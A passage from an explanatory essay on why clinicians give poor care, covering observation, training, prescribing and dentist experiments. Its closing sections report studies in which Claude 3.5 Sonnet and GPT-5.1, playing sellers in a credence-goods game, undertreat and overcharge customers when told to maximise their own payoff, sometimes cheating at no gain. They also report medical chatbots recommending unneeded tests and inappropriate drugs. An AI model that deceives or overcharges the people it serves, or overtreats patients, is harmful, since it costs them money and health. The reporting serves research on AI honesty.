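*Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap Between a Doctor's Best* (Leonard and Masatu, 2008) describes the design in more detail. The interviews covered 320 patients at 11 facilities. A doctor on the team sat in on the consultations of 12 clinicians, while others at the same facilities worked unobserved. The unobserved clinicians' behavior did not change significantly when the team arrived, so the time of day or a different mix of patients is unlikely to have caused the jump.

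The observers gave no advice, and the team had told the clinicians that the research would not affect them. The clinicians therefore improved without lessons or rewards, whereas Jackson and Schneider's mechanics got checklists as well as monitoring. An observer from the same profession may still remind clinicians of what they learned in training, but they must already have known it. They are also unlikely to have learned a new skill and lost it again after 15 patients.

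Leonard and Masatu express the idea in a simple formula. Write $\theta$ for the best care a clinician can give, $s$ for the scrutiny he is under, and $\lambda(s)$ for the fraction of his best that he chooses to deliver. The quality of his care is then

$$q = \lambda(s)\,\theta, \qquad 0 < \lambda(s) < 1.$$

Two clinicians might each complete 50 per cent of the recommended steps on an ordinary day, even though one could complete 60 per cent if he tried and the other is already close to his limit. If someone observed them, the first would improve by up to 10 percentage points and the second would hardly change.

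In the 2008 paper, the average clinician completed about 50 per cent of the recommended questions and examinations, and about 10 percentage points more when the team arrived. Clinicians could therefore do at least a fifth of the steps they normally left out. If clinicians do their best work when observed, as Leonard and Masatu assume, they either could not do the other four-fifths or thought them unnecessary. But a silent visitor with no power over their jobs may not bring out their best work, so low effort may explain more than a fifth of the omissions.

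Clinicians can reasonably omit some steps, because some questions add little once the illness is clear. Even at the best organisation in the study, clinicians completed only 75 per cent of the steps. Clinicians may also ask extra questions for show when they are watched. Leonard and Masatu measured what clinicians did and whether patients were satisfied, but not whether patients recovered.

The improvement came mostly from clinicians in the public service. Those in private and church facilities changed much less. Leonard and Masatu take this as a sign that they were already working closer to their best, though the clinicians may instead have cared less about the visitor's opinion. The first explanation fits better with Madhya Pradesh, where the same doctors did more in private practice than in public. It also fits with how public facilities were run. The person in charge usually had little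 power over hiring or pay, so a supervisor who found bad work could do little about it. One clinician told the researchers that in a typical inspection, the supervisor stayed in his air-conditioned car and asked for the logbooks he had to sign.

### Laboratory tests that fell under observation

A clinician who improves under observation may have been cheating rather than saving effort. The direction of the change can help separate the two, because a clinician who has been saving effort will do more when watched, while one who has been selling unnecessary services will sell fewer.

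Leonard and Masatu found both patterns in laboratory tests. At three organisations, clinicians ordered more tests when the observer had just arrived and fewer as they got used to being watched. At another, clinicians ordered fewer tests at first and more later, although they examined patients just as thoroughly throughout. The observers, who were doctors, had already worried that this organisation ordered tests the patients' symptoms did not call for.

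Before analysing these results, the researchers asked the head of one of the organisation's facilities about the tests. He said the organisation had told its clinicians to order more tests because many patients rarely saw a doctor and might have undetected illnesses. The researchers replied that this was fine if the patients agreed, but that it seemed dishonest to let them pay for tests they believed their symptoms required. He agreed and said it was time to review the policy.

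Leonard and Masatu do not accuse the organisation of dishonest intent. The clinicians may have thought the tests were useful but felt awkward ordering them in front of a colleague. Because the study compared several organisations, one unusual result could also be due to chance, though the observers' separate concerns make that less likely. The finding does show that these clinicians could order fewer tests when they chose to, so ignorance alone does not explain their usual number.

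### Training informal providers in West Bengal

Observation and private practice can reveal skill that a clinician already has, but to find out how much bad care comes from missing knowledge, researchers have to train clinicians. *The impact of training informal health care providers in India* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 304 people in West Bengal who treated patients but had no medical degree. Three-quarters of them had no formal training. The researchers offered a random half a course of 72 sessions over nine months, run by the Liver Foundation, a local public health organisation. The other half could take the course the following year.

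The researchers began sending disguised patients to both groups three to six months after the course ended. The patients complained of chest pain, difficulty breathing or a child's diarrhoea. Neither the teachers nor the providers knew which illnesses the researchers would use, so the teachers could not tailor the course to the test. The patients did not know which providers had been offered the course.

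Providers in the training group completed 4.1 percentage points more of the checklist, a relative increase of 15 per cent. The share of cases they managed correctly was 7.9 percentage points higher, on a lenient standard that allowed unnecessary extras. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this second effect runs from 0.4 to 15.5 points, so the true benefit could be very small or about twice the estimate.

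The 7.9-point increase was a relative improvement of 14 per cent, which implies that the untrained group managed about 56 per cent of cases correctly and 44 per cent incorrectly. If the course worked only by adding knowledge, lack of knowledge accounted for at least 8 of those 44 failures per 100 cases, or nearly a fifth. But average attendance was only 56 per cent, and if the benefit grows in proportion to attendance, full attendance would produce a gain of about 14 points and remove nearly a third of the failures.

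This is about the same as the gap between untrained providers and doctors at the local public clinics, who managed 14.7 percentage points more cases correctly. Das and colleagues conclude that the full course would almost close the gap. But the researchers visited only 11 public clinics, and the confidence interval for the gap runs from just below zero to 30 points.

The remaining failures could have any cause. They may reflect a good deal of ignorance as well as low effort, because one course cannot teach providers everything they don't know. Some of the improvement may also have come from greater effort, if nine months with a respected organisation made the providers prouder of their work.

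The Indian Medical Association had opposed such training, arguing that these providers were already breaking the law and would break it more. The president of its Kolkata branch compared the idea to "teaching burglars how to steal more effectively". If informal providers were mainly cheats, better medical knowledge might help them sell more drugs. The trial found no increase in rule-breaking or in unnecessary medicines. The trained providers also attracted about one or two more patients a day. MIT News reported in 2016 that the state was scaling up the programme.

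The course did not reduce the use of unnecessary medicines and antibiotics, even though it emphasised avoiding harmful practices. Abhijit Banerjee, one of the researchers, gave two reasons, according to Asian Scientist's *Training Informal Healthcare Providers In India*: patients want drugs and feel cheated if they get none, and providers make money by selling them. Either reason would explain why the course improved necessary treatment without reducing unnecessary treatment. The result would also make sense if providers had not learned what the course taught about avoiding harmful practices.

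Results from the public clinics in the same trial suggest that neither profit nor lack of training alone explains unnecessary prescribing. Clinic staff gave unnecessary antibiotics to about 67 per cent of the disguised patients, while informal providers gave them to about 48 per cent. In Madhya Pradesh, too, doctors with a medical degree were 27 percentage points more likely than other providers to give an unnecessary antibiotic. Das and colleagues ask whether professional norms are responsible, or whether a degree makes doctors feel entitled to prescribe such drugs. After the West Bengal trial, the researchers planned to test whether patients who knew more about the harm from unnecessary drugs would receive fewer of them.

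## Changing the patient's request or the clinician's profit

Abhijit Banerjee gives two explanations for unnecessary drugs in West Bengal: patients want them, and providers earn money from them. Both predict the same prescriptions, but researchers can separate them by changing a sentence or two of a standardized patient's script. The patient can ask for a particular treatment, which changes what the clinician thinks he wants, or say he will buy the medicine elsewhere, which removes the clinician's profit on the sale. Because of random assignment, as in the computer-shop experiments, clinicians' ignorance cannot explain a difference between the groups.

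### Rehydration salts in Karnataka and Bihar

Diarrhoea kills nearly 500,000 children a year, and oral rehydration salts could save almost all of them. *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) tested three explanations at once for the know-do gap in prescribing the salts. Providers might think patients dislike the salts, which taste bad, bring no visible relief and hardly seem like medicine. They might prefer to sell antibiotics, which earn nearly twice the profit. Or they might have run out of the salts and recommend something else to avoid losing the sale.

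The experiment covered private clinics and pharmacies in 253 medium-sized towns in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, and Karnataka, which is richer than average. In 2022, actors visited them without a child, posing as fathers of a two-year-old with diarrhoea. In their *Pre-analysis plan for “What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea”*, Wagner, Zutshi and colleagues chose symptoms that matched rotavirus, an infection that antibiotics cannot treat. They also planned for every actor to play every role, so that no group of providers would meet only the most persuasive actors.

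The trial's public registration, *What Drives Poor Care for Child Diarrhea?* (2021), lists 2,282 visits, one to each provider. The father expressed a preference for the salts in 572 visits and for antibiotics in 569. In 560 he left the choice to the provider, and in the other 581 he did the same but said he would buy the medicine elsewhere. In a second experiment on the same providers, the researchers gave every provider in half of the towns a free six-week supply of the salts.

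The table shows how each change affected the share of providers who prescribed or dispensed the salts, and how much of the underprescription Wagner and colleagues attribute to each barrier.

| Change | Average effect (percentage points) | Effect in a subgroup (percentage points) | Share of underprescription explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father prefers the salts | +27 | not applicable | 42 |
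| Provider has a free supply | +7 | +17 at clinics that sell medicines | 6 |
| Father will buy elsewhere | none | +9 at pharmacies | 5 |

When fathers stated no preference, 28 per cent got the salts or a prescription for them, compared with 55 per cent when fathers said they wanted the salts. Based on the number of visits, a simple 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 21 to 33 percentage points. So about 27 of every 72 failures among fathers who stated no preference would have been avoided if the father had shown that he wanted the salts. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for those failures, because the providers could have given the right treatment.

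However, stating a preference for the salts also reminds a provider who had forgotten them. The actors said that they had used the salts before or asked whether they could use them, according to The South First, an Indian news site. A script that mentioned the salts without asking for them could separate the effect of the reminder from that of the request. For instance, the father might say that a neighbour's child had taken them and hated the taste. If prescribing still rose, forgetfulness would explain part of the 27 points.

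### How the researchers calculated the shares

The effect of removing a barrier does not show how much bad care the barrier causes, because a powerful barrier may be rare. Wagner and colleagues therefore combined the effects from the experiment with surveys of how common each barrier is. Their plan gives the formula for patients' wishes. Write $b_0$ for the chance that a patient with no stated preference gets the salts, $b_1$ for the change when he asks for them, and $b_2$ for the change when he asks for antibiotics. If a share $s_1$ of real patients ask for the salts and $s_2$ ask for antibiotics, the share of all patients who get the salts is

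$$P = b_0 + s_1 b_1 + s_2 b_2.$$

The researchers can then raise $s_1$ and recalculate $P$ to see how many more patients would get the salts. For stock-outs, they planned to multiply the effect of having the salts in stock by the share of providers who had none. They don't need to do this for profit, because the average effect of buying elsewhere already includes providers with and without something to sell.

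A rough calculation shows what the largest share means. The South First reports that 16 per cent of the parents surveyed had expressed a preference for the salts when they sought care. Leaving out requests for antibiotics, $P$ is then 28 + 0.16 × 27, or about 32 per cent. If every parent asked for the salts, $P$ would be 55 per cent, and about a third of the missing prescriptions would disappear. Dividing 27 by 72 gives 38 per cent. Both figures assume that every parent makes the wish plain. The published 42 per cent comes from a fuller calculation but is of the same order.

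Wagner and colleagues attribute the 42 per cent to providers' misperceptions. Providers thought that only 18 per cent of their patients wanted the salts, whereas 48 per cent of parents in the survey considered them the best treatment. The providers' estimate was close to the share who had asked for the salts, 16 per cent, so their mistake was about the parents who said nothing.

Correcting that mistake might achieve much less than persuading every parent to speak up. Suppose that a provider's willingness to give the salts rises in proportion to the chance that the patient wants them. Providers prescribe the salts 28 per cent of the time when they put that chance at 18 per cent, and 55 per cent of the time when they are certain. Raising their estimate to 48 per cent would then increase prescribing by about 10 points, or a seventh of the failures to prescribe them. The gain could be much larger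 if providers give every silent parent whichever treatment they think is most popular, because they would switch all of these patients to the salts on learning that parents prefer them to any other treatment.

The belief may also have been true once. Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley (2013), in *Treatment of diarrhea in young children*, surveyed 404 caregivers in India in 2012. When asked which diarrhoea medicine was the strongest, 62 per cent ranked antibiotics first and 23 per cent ranked the salts first. The later survey used a different question and covered different places, so the two do not measure a trend. Still, a provider who formed his view of parents' wishes in those years might have held an outdated belief rather than been careless.

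### Whether pleasing a patient is a profit motive

The 5 per cent attributed to financial incentives covers only the profit on the medicine. One Health Trust (2024), a public health organisation, points out that doctors may also have a financial reason to do what they think the patient wants. Dr S. in Delhi gave needless drugs because he expected that a mother given only salt and sugar in water would never come back. The script removed the profit on the medicine, but a father who bought it elsewhere still paid any consultation fee and might return with his next sick child.

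The failures behind the 42 per cent are therefore as hard to classify as Dr S.'s prescriptions. In their plan, Wagner and colleagues expected requests to have more influence in towns with more competing providers. That pattern would suggest that providers give way because they fear losing customers, since a provider who just likes to please people should have no reason to give way more readily where there is more competition.

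The experiment found no average effect of profit, but it could have missed a small one, because with about 570 visits in each group the margin of error is roughly 5 percentage points either way. In the registered script, the father also had an uncle with a drug shop who would give him the medicine free but knew little about treatment. This removes the father's costs as well as the provider's profit, so a kind provider might recommend a more expensive medicine than he would to a father who had to pay. That could partly offset any effect of removing the profit. In their summary of the results, Wagner and colleagues mention only that the father would buy elsewhere, so the final wording may have avoided the problem.

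The free supply keeps salts in stock, but it also raises the clinic's profit on them, because the clinic pays nothing for them and keeps the whole sale price. The plan mentions this, and also that a box of salts in the clinic may serve as a reminder. The 17-point effect at clinics that sell medicines could reflect the availability of the salts, the higher profit or the reminder.

The three barriers together account for 53 per cent of the underprescription. Sharon Reynolds, writing for the US National Institutes of Health, notes that researchers still have to identify the others. Of the fathers who preferred the salts, 45 per cent got neither the salts nor a prescription, though their providers can hardly have thought they wanted something else. Some providers may not have known to recommend the salts, since 28 per cent of those in Mohanan and colleagues' earlier study in rural India failed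 to do so even in a vignette. Other providers may have thought the child's illness too mild to need the salts, or prescribed from habit without considering the request.

### Antibiotics and insured patients in China

Profit played a much larger role in experiments in China. In two studies published in 2011 and 2014, Janet Currie, Wanchuan Lin and colleagues used standardized patients to find out why doctors prescribe antibiotics that adults do not need. According to Wagner and colleagues, doctors overprescribed only when they had a financial incentive, and patients' preferences had little effect. Elsewhere in the same plan, they say that both profit and preferences contributed, so the finding about profit is firmer than the one about preferences.

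The contrast with India is smaller than it seems, because the Chinese study measured antibiotics given to patients who did not need them, while the Indian study measured how often children did not get the salts they needed. A provider who profits from antibiotics has good reason to prescribe them but little reason to leave out the salts, since he can sell both. The shares of 42, 6 and 5 per cent apply only to the salts, so profit could in principle explain every needless antibiotic in the Indian experiment and still explain almost none of the missing salts.

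How clinicians earn their income also matters. In the Chinese tuberculosis study, doctors' pay depended partly on drug sales. Many of the Indian providers wrote prescriptions for other shops to fill, so they lost no profit when the father said he would buy elsewhere. Averaging them with providers who do sell medicines dilutes any effect of profit. Profit did have an effect at pharmacies, which depend on medicine sales, but even there it was 9 points, a third of the average effect of asking for the salts.

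When patients are insured, it is harder to tell whether a doctor is acting for profit or out of concern for the patient. In Fangwen Lu's 2014 field experiment, Chinese doctors wrote significantly more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, according to *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023). The Austrian computer shops also charged insured customers more, but doctors have a better justification. An expensive drug may work slightly better or have fewer side effects, so a considerate doctor might prescribe it to anyone who does not have to pay for it and spare uninsured patients the expense.

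A researcher has to vary the doctor's gain as well as the patient's insurance to tell whether doctors prescribe more to insured patients out of consideration or for profit. Let $D_1$ be the extra spending on insured patients when the doctor earns a share of it, and $D_0$ the extra spending when he earns nothing. Consideration should raise both by about the same amount, so $D_1 - D_0$ measures the part due to profit. In an invented example, a doctor who earns a share prescribes drugs worth 140 yuan to insured patients and 100 to uninsured ones, while a doctor who earns nothing prescribes 110 and 100. Then $D_1$ is 40 yuan and $D_0$ is 10, so profit accounts for 30 of the 40 yuan. Lu, who varied the doctor's gain in this way, analyses the prescriptions as an agency problem, a conflict between an expert's interests and those of the person he acts for.

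### One patient and 180 dentists

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Mimra, Gottschalk and Waibel (2018) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. They varied what the dentists believed about the patient, but not what the dentists earned. At least 46 visits, more than one in four, ended with a recommendation to treat. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer count this experiment as evidence of fraud.

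The lower limit on dishonest recommendations is zero, as it was for the needless starter motors. A small rate of honest error is enough to produce a result like this, because a dentist has many chances to make a mistake. An adult usually has 28 teeth, not counting wisdom teeth. If an honest dentist wrongly sees a cavity in any given sound tooth 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole mouth is

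$$1 - 0.99^{28} \approx 0.25.$$

A dentist who is right about 99 teeth in 100 would therefore recommend needless treatment to a quarter of healthy patients. The 1 per cent error rate is an assumption, but the example shows that researchers cannot distinguish fraud from error using only the overall rate of needless recommendations.

Another difficulty is that all 180 dentists examined the same mouth. If one tooth has an ambiguous shadow on the X-ray, the experiment measures how dentists judge that shadow rather than how often they overtreat people in general. Knowing which teeth they recommended filling would help. If most of the 46 or more dentists wanted to fill the same tooth, they probably disagreed with the researchers about something that was really there. If they chose teeth all over the mouth, a shared doubt would be a poor explanation, though random mistakes and invented cavities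 would both remain possible.

The differences between visits are more informative than the rate. Dentists who could offer an appointment soon, which suggests they had few patients, recommended treatment significantly more often. A dentist with free time has a reason to recommend unnecessary treatment. But the researchers did not determine how busy each dentist was, and a dentist who diagnoses poorly may have free time because patients have left. In that case incompetence would explain both the free appointments and the needless fillings.

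The patient's apparent social status provides better evidence, since the researchers varied it themselves. Dentists recommended needless treatment significantly less often when the patient seemed to have higher status, at least when he gave only the standard information. The teeth were the same in both roles, so the X-ray alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps dentists thought the better-off patient was more likely to seek a second opinion or complain.

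Even this has a possible innocent explanation. A dentist who is unsure about a shadow can fill the tooth now or look at it again in six months. Waiting makes sense only if he expects the patient to return, and he may think a patient who seems poor is less likely to. He would then be treating the same uncertain finding differently for the patient's sake. This explanation would be much less plausible if he recommended filling a tooth with no doubtful shadow.

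Mimra and colleagues also had the patient appear better informed in some visits, which did not significantly reduce overtreatment. A clinician who cheats should be more careful with an informed patient, so this result is weak evidence of honest error. If half of the visits used each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points, so a fall in overtreatment from 30 to 20 per cent could easily have gone undetected.

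### Caution and kindness

A clinician who is unsure of the diagnosis may overtreat because he is afraid of doing too little. He may also overtreat an insured patient as a favour. *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard* (Lagarde and Blaauw, 2022) examines this second motive among South African doctors. Benevolent provider moral hazard occurs when a doctor does more for an insured patient because the insurer will pay, although he gains nothing himself. A repair shop that pads an insured customer's bill does so for profit, but in both cases the insurer pays for unnecessary services.

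Both motives are easier to follow in a laboratory market, because the researchers set the seller's profit and the reliability of her diagnosis. Balafoutas and colleagues had 576 students at the University of Innsbruck play sellers and customers over 24 rounds. Four in ten customers had a major problem and the rest had a minor one. As in the standard model, only the expensive treatment solved a major problem. It cost the seller 60 points, and the cheap treatment cost her 20. A customer gained 150 points if the problem was solved. If the seller used the cheap treatment on a major problem, she had to pay the customer 50 points in compensation.

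In one version, the seller's diagnosis was always right. In another, it was right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose that such a diagnosis indicates a minor problem. The chance that the problem is really major is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} \approx 0.22.$$

The table shows what each side can then expect when the prices are 60 and 100, which give the seller a margin of 40 on either treatment. It leaves out the diagnosis cost and the insurance premium, which do not depend on the treatment.

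| Expected result (points) | Cheap treatment | Expensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 28.9 | 40 |
| Uninsured customer | 67.8 | 50 |
| Insured customer | 127.8 | 150 |

A selfish seller overtreats out of caution. She chooses the expensive treatment, although it has no higher margin, because it removes the risk of paying compensation. An uninsured customer would be better off if the seller followed the diagnosis, since the lower price outweighs the risk of failure. A seller who cares about the customer will therefore follow it, but only if she values his gain at more than about 62 per cent of her own.

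Insurance reverses the effect of kindness. The insured customer pays nothing extra for the expensive treatment and is certain it will work, so a kind seller and a cautious one both choose it at the insurer's expense. The extra treatment costs 40 points to provide and prevents an expected loss of only 33. *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World* (2023), an earlier version of the study, concludes that more altruistic experts tend to overtreat when an insurer pays.

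The students' behaviour supports only part of this. Sellers followed the diagnosis 76.8 per cent of the time when it was always right and 70.4 per cent when it was not, so uncertainty made them ignore it more often. But they ignored even a perfect diagnosis in 23 per cent of cases. Neither caution nor kindness explains this, because a perfect diagnosis identifies the treatment that will work. If sellers would have ignored the uncertain diagnosis just as often for other reasons, uncertainty accounts for only about a fifth of the cases in which they ignored it.

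Prices help show whether sellers used uncertainty as an excuse to pursue profit. In some rounds, the cheap treatment had the higher margin, so a seller who cared only about her expected profit would have followed the diagnosis whether it was perfect or only 70 per cent reliable. Yet sellers followed it significantly less often when it was unreliable, so some must have been cautious, concerned for the customer or confused. When the expensive treatment had the higher margin, uncertainty made no significant difference. Balafoutas and colleagues add that an uncertain diagnosis may give a seller an excuse, since she can tell herself that the cheap treatment might have failed. An observer could not tell this seller from a cautious one, and the seller herself may not be sure of her motive.

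The evidence for kindness is weaker. Insurance reduced the rate at which sellers followed the diagnosis from 75.9 to 71.5 per cent, as both motives predict. But before the market opened, the researchers had also measured how much each seller cared about other people by asking the students to make online choices about dividing money. If kindness caused the overtreatment of insured customers, the most generous sellers should have ignored the diagnosis most often. Balafoutas and colleagues found no such relationship. If caution caused it, sellers who disliked risk should have ignored the diagnosis more often than the rest, but they did not clearly do so. The model shows that kind and careful people can overtreat, but this experiment does not show that they were the sellers who did.

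Kinder sellers did put more effort into diagnosis. In a third version of the market, sellers chose how reliable a diagnosis to buy, from a free one no better than a coin toss to a fully accurate one for 10 points. The fully accurate diagnosis was worth more to the seller and customer combined than it cost, but sellers bought it only 14 per cent of the time. They bought no information in 16 per cent of rounds with uninsured customers and 21 per cent with insured ones. Customers in this market were usually better off than sellers, and sellers who had shown more concern for people better off than themselves bought more reliable diagnoses.

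## Experiments with AI systems in the expert's role

Balafoutas and colleagues had to infer from their students' choices how selfish, kind or cautious each seller was. When a large language model plays the seller, the experimenter can instead write the seller's goal into the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. Such a model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, so it can answer questions and follow instructions.

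Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put such a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, into the standard laboratory market for credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the same game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Four sellers compete for four customers, each of whom is equally likely to have a major or a minor problem. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only a minor problem, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves either. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, and the customers then choose a seller or stay out of the market and get 1.6 points. A customer who chooses a seller gains 10 points if the treatment works, and pays the seller even if it fails.

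As is standard in such markets, the experimenter tells the sellers which problem each customer has, so diagnostic incompetence does not affect the game's measure of dishonesty.

### One round of the game

The table shows what each choice is worth when a seller posts prices of 4 and 8, as Claude did in several versions of the game.

| Problem | What the seller does | Seller earns | Customer earns | Total |
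|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Expensive treatment, charges 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Major | Cheap treatment, charges 4 (undertreatment) | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Major | Cheap treatment, charges 8 (undertreatment and overcharging) | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| Minor | Cheap treatment, charges 4 (honest) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Minor | Expensive treatment, charges 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Minor | Cheap treatment, charges 8 (overcharging) | 6 | 2 | 8 |

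A selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment, charges 8 points and earns 6 each time. Customers who buy from such a seller lose 3 points on average, so they do better by staying out if they expect this. If they trusted the seller to be honest, they would expect to gain 4 points.

The researchers ran the game under three sets of rules. In the free market, sellers could choose any treatment and either price. Under verifiability, customers could see which treatment they got, so the seller had to charge the matching price. Under liability, the seller had to solve the customer's problem but could still overcharge or overtreat a customer whose problem was minor.

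They also varied the seller's objective. In separate prompts, they told the model to maximise only its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the customer, or to maximise their combined payoff. A fourth prompt gave no objective. The instructions called the seller "Player A" and the customer "Player B", so the model was not explicitly playing a doctor or a mechanic.

### Honesty on instruction

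In Erlei's free market, Claude always undertreated and overcharged when its objective was its own payoff, and it often cheated when it had no objective. It was mostly honest with either of the other two objectives. Claude made these decisions about what to do if a customer came. It also played the customers, and none approached a seller in the free market or under verifiability.

GPT-5.1 behaved similarly when Erlei and Meub ran the game for a single round. When the same players met for 16 rounds, competition soon brought prices down far enough to attract customers. The next table gives the rates of undertreatment and overcharging in the free market over those rounds. "Reputation" means that customers could recognise a seller they had used before. The human figures come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

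| Seller | Undertreatment, no reputation (%) | Overcharging, no reputation (%) | Undertreatment, reputation (%) | Overcharging, reputation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73 | 79 | 64 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100 | 62 | 87 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2 | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt cut undertreatment from 100 per cent to almost zero. The model had the correct diagnosis in every case, so its skill cannot explain the difference.

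The 62 per cent is harder to interpret. It suggests that GPT-5.1 overcharged less when customers could not recognise it, but Erlei and Meub's analysis of everything the sellers intended to do shows slightly more overcharging in that case. The table may count only completed sales, in which case a few popular sellers could have a large effect on the rate, since a seller with any customers typically served about three of the four.

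Under liability, Claude still overcharged 92 per cent of the time when its objective was the combined payoff of customer and seller. Overcharging a customer with a minor problem moves 4 points from the customer to the seller and leaves the total at 8, so this objective gives no reason to avoid it. With the fairness objective, Claude charged the honest price 98 per cent of the time.

The fairness objective led GPT-5.1 to overtreat instead. In a single round of the free market, its prices averaged 4 and 8. At those prices, an honest seller earns 2 points from a customer with a minor problem, and the customer gains 6. If the seller overtreats, both get 2, which is more equal, but the customer gets 4 points less and the seller earns no more. Erlei and Meub found a little of this overtreatment in the single-round game and much more over 16 rounds. An investigator who saw only the needless treatments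 might suspect greed, even though the seller had been instructed to be fair.

### Cheating that earned nothing

In another version of Erlei's experiment, the customers were real people, and Erlei told Claude in the prompt that its choices would affect their earnings. Claude's objective was still to maximise the seller's payoff. Erlei also gave it 300 examples of how human customers had responded to prices. Under verifiability, Claude posted prices of 4 and 8, which earn the seller 2 points from either treatment, but it gave every customer the cheaper treatment. Customers with a major problem lost 4 points instead of gaining 2, and the seller was no better off.

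Neither profit nor ignorance of the customer's problem explains this. The prompt made the seller's payoff the only goal, so either treatment satisfied the instruction, whatever the customer lost. The standard theory assumes that a seller who earns the same from either treatment will be honest, and Erlei's human sellers mostly were.

Some choices look more like mistakes. In the market where Claude played every role, sellers with the fairness objective still undertreated in about half of cases under verifiability. At prices of 4 and 8, undertreatment leaves the customer with 6 points less than the seller, while honest treatment would give them equal payoffs. With the combined payoff as its objective, GPT-5.1 sometimes priced the expensive treatment below its cost, so an honest seller lost money.

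The game therefore removes errors of diagnosis but not errors of reasoning. Erlei reduced reasoning errors by choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered all the comprehension questions correctly. He also tried Claude Opus, GPT-4o and several versions of Meta's Llama, but they had trouble with the logic of the game and often gave nonsensical explanations for their choices. Because the study excludes these models, it is a poor guide to how often AI systems in general fail through incompetence.

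### Comparing the models with people

Erlei recruited about 300 people in the United States to play the sellers online. Between 15 and 20 per cent of them overcharged, and roughly 30 per cent planned to cheat at least one of their four customers. Claude was far less honest than the human sellers when its objective was its own payoff. In the free market, each group of four customers earned a total of 7.4 points with human sellers but only 3.6 with Claude when it was not given the extra examples. Human sellers earned 3.2 points, while Claude earned 5.2.

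The laboratory participants in the 2011 experiment were much less honest than Erlei's. Their 73 per cent rate of undertreatment is closer to GPT-5.1's rate without an objective than to that of Erlei's sellers. Whether a language model seems less honest than people therefore depends heavily on which people researchers compare it with. Erlei's participants played single rounds, whereas the laboratory participants played repeatedly and could adjust to one another. Erlei also excluded anyone who failed the comprehension questions, which removed about 60 per cent of those who started.

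Even in the version without an objective, the model was told to act as a participant and find a strategy for the game. Outside the liability market, it was also told that the seller had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem. A model could reasonably take this as an invitation to win points, so this version may not show how honest a model is when left to itself. People also treat bluffing in a game differently from lying to a patient, so the rates are weak evidence of what either model would do in a clinic.

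If an AI system's honesty depends on its objective, the motive to examine is that of the person who sets the objective. Erlei tested this by letting human sellers delegate their decisions to Claude, and most did. When sellers could also choose Claude's objective, about a fifth chose fairness, and most of the others chose either their own payoff or the combined payoff. A small majority gave some weight to the customer.

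In the free market, 53 per cent of customers chose a Claude seller with a selfish objective when the objective was hidden, probably because its prices were lower. When customers could see the objective, only 11 per cent did so, and the share choosing a seller that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20 to 58 per cent. A patient who consults a medical chatbot usually cannot see its instructions, which may not include a simple objective.

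### Chatbots and scripted patients

Medical chatbots have to diagnose patients, so scripted patients can test their skill as well as their tendency to overtreat. In *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (2025), Si, Meng and colleagues tested ERNIE Bot, Baidu's popular Chinese chatbot. Between December 2023 and April 2024, two trained patients held 384 consultations with its free version, half about asthma and half about unstable angina. They opened with a complaint, gave scripted answers to the chatbot's questions, and then asked for a diagnosis.

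A working-paper version, *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (2025), includes the scripts. The angina patient has had occasional chest pain for a year, but in the past week the pain has become more frequent and started to occur at rest. An elder brother has had similar symptoms. The asthma patient has wheezed and coughed on and off for two years, usually in cold air, and has a history of allergic rhinitis. The researchers chose cases that a doctor could diagnose from the patient's answers alone.

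In 2025, the researchers used the same cases to test two other chatbots, ChatGPT-4o from OpenAI and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also sent standardized patients to primary care doctors in Luohe, a city in central China. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which illnesses the researchers would use.

| Result | ERNIE Bot | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
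| Consultations | 384 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Essential questions and tests covered (%) | 20.3 | 53.3 | 64.6 | 37.1 |
| Correct diagnosis (%) | 77.3 | 92.5 | 100 | 25.0 |
| At least one correct drug (%) | 94.3 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
| At least one unneeded test (%) | 91.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 35.0 |
| At least one inappropriate drug (%) | 57.8 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Average number of drugs | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 0.65 |

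The chatbots were much better than the doctors at naming the illness and a suitable drug, but they also recommended unneeded tests and inappropriate drugs much more often. Si and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a pilot study covering nine illnesses with an older version of ChatGPT.

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. A consultation counted as correct if any of the diagnoses was right and any of the drugs was suitable, so a chatbot that gave a long list had more chances to succeed, though also more chances to include something inappropriate. When the researchers counted only ERNIE Bot's first answer, its accuracy fell from 77.3 to 55.5 per cent for diagnoses and from 94.3 to 86.2 per cent for drugs. Both were still far above the doctors' results.

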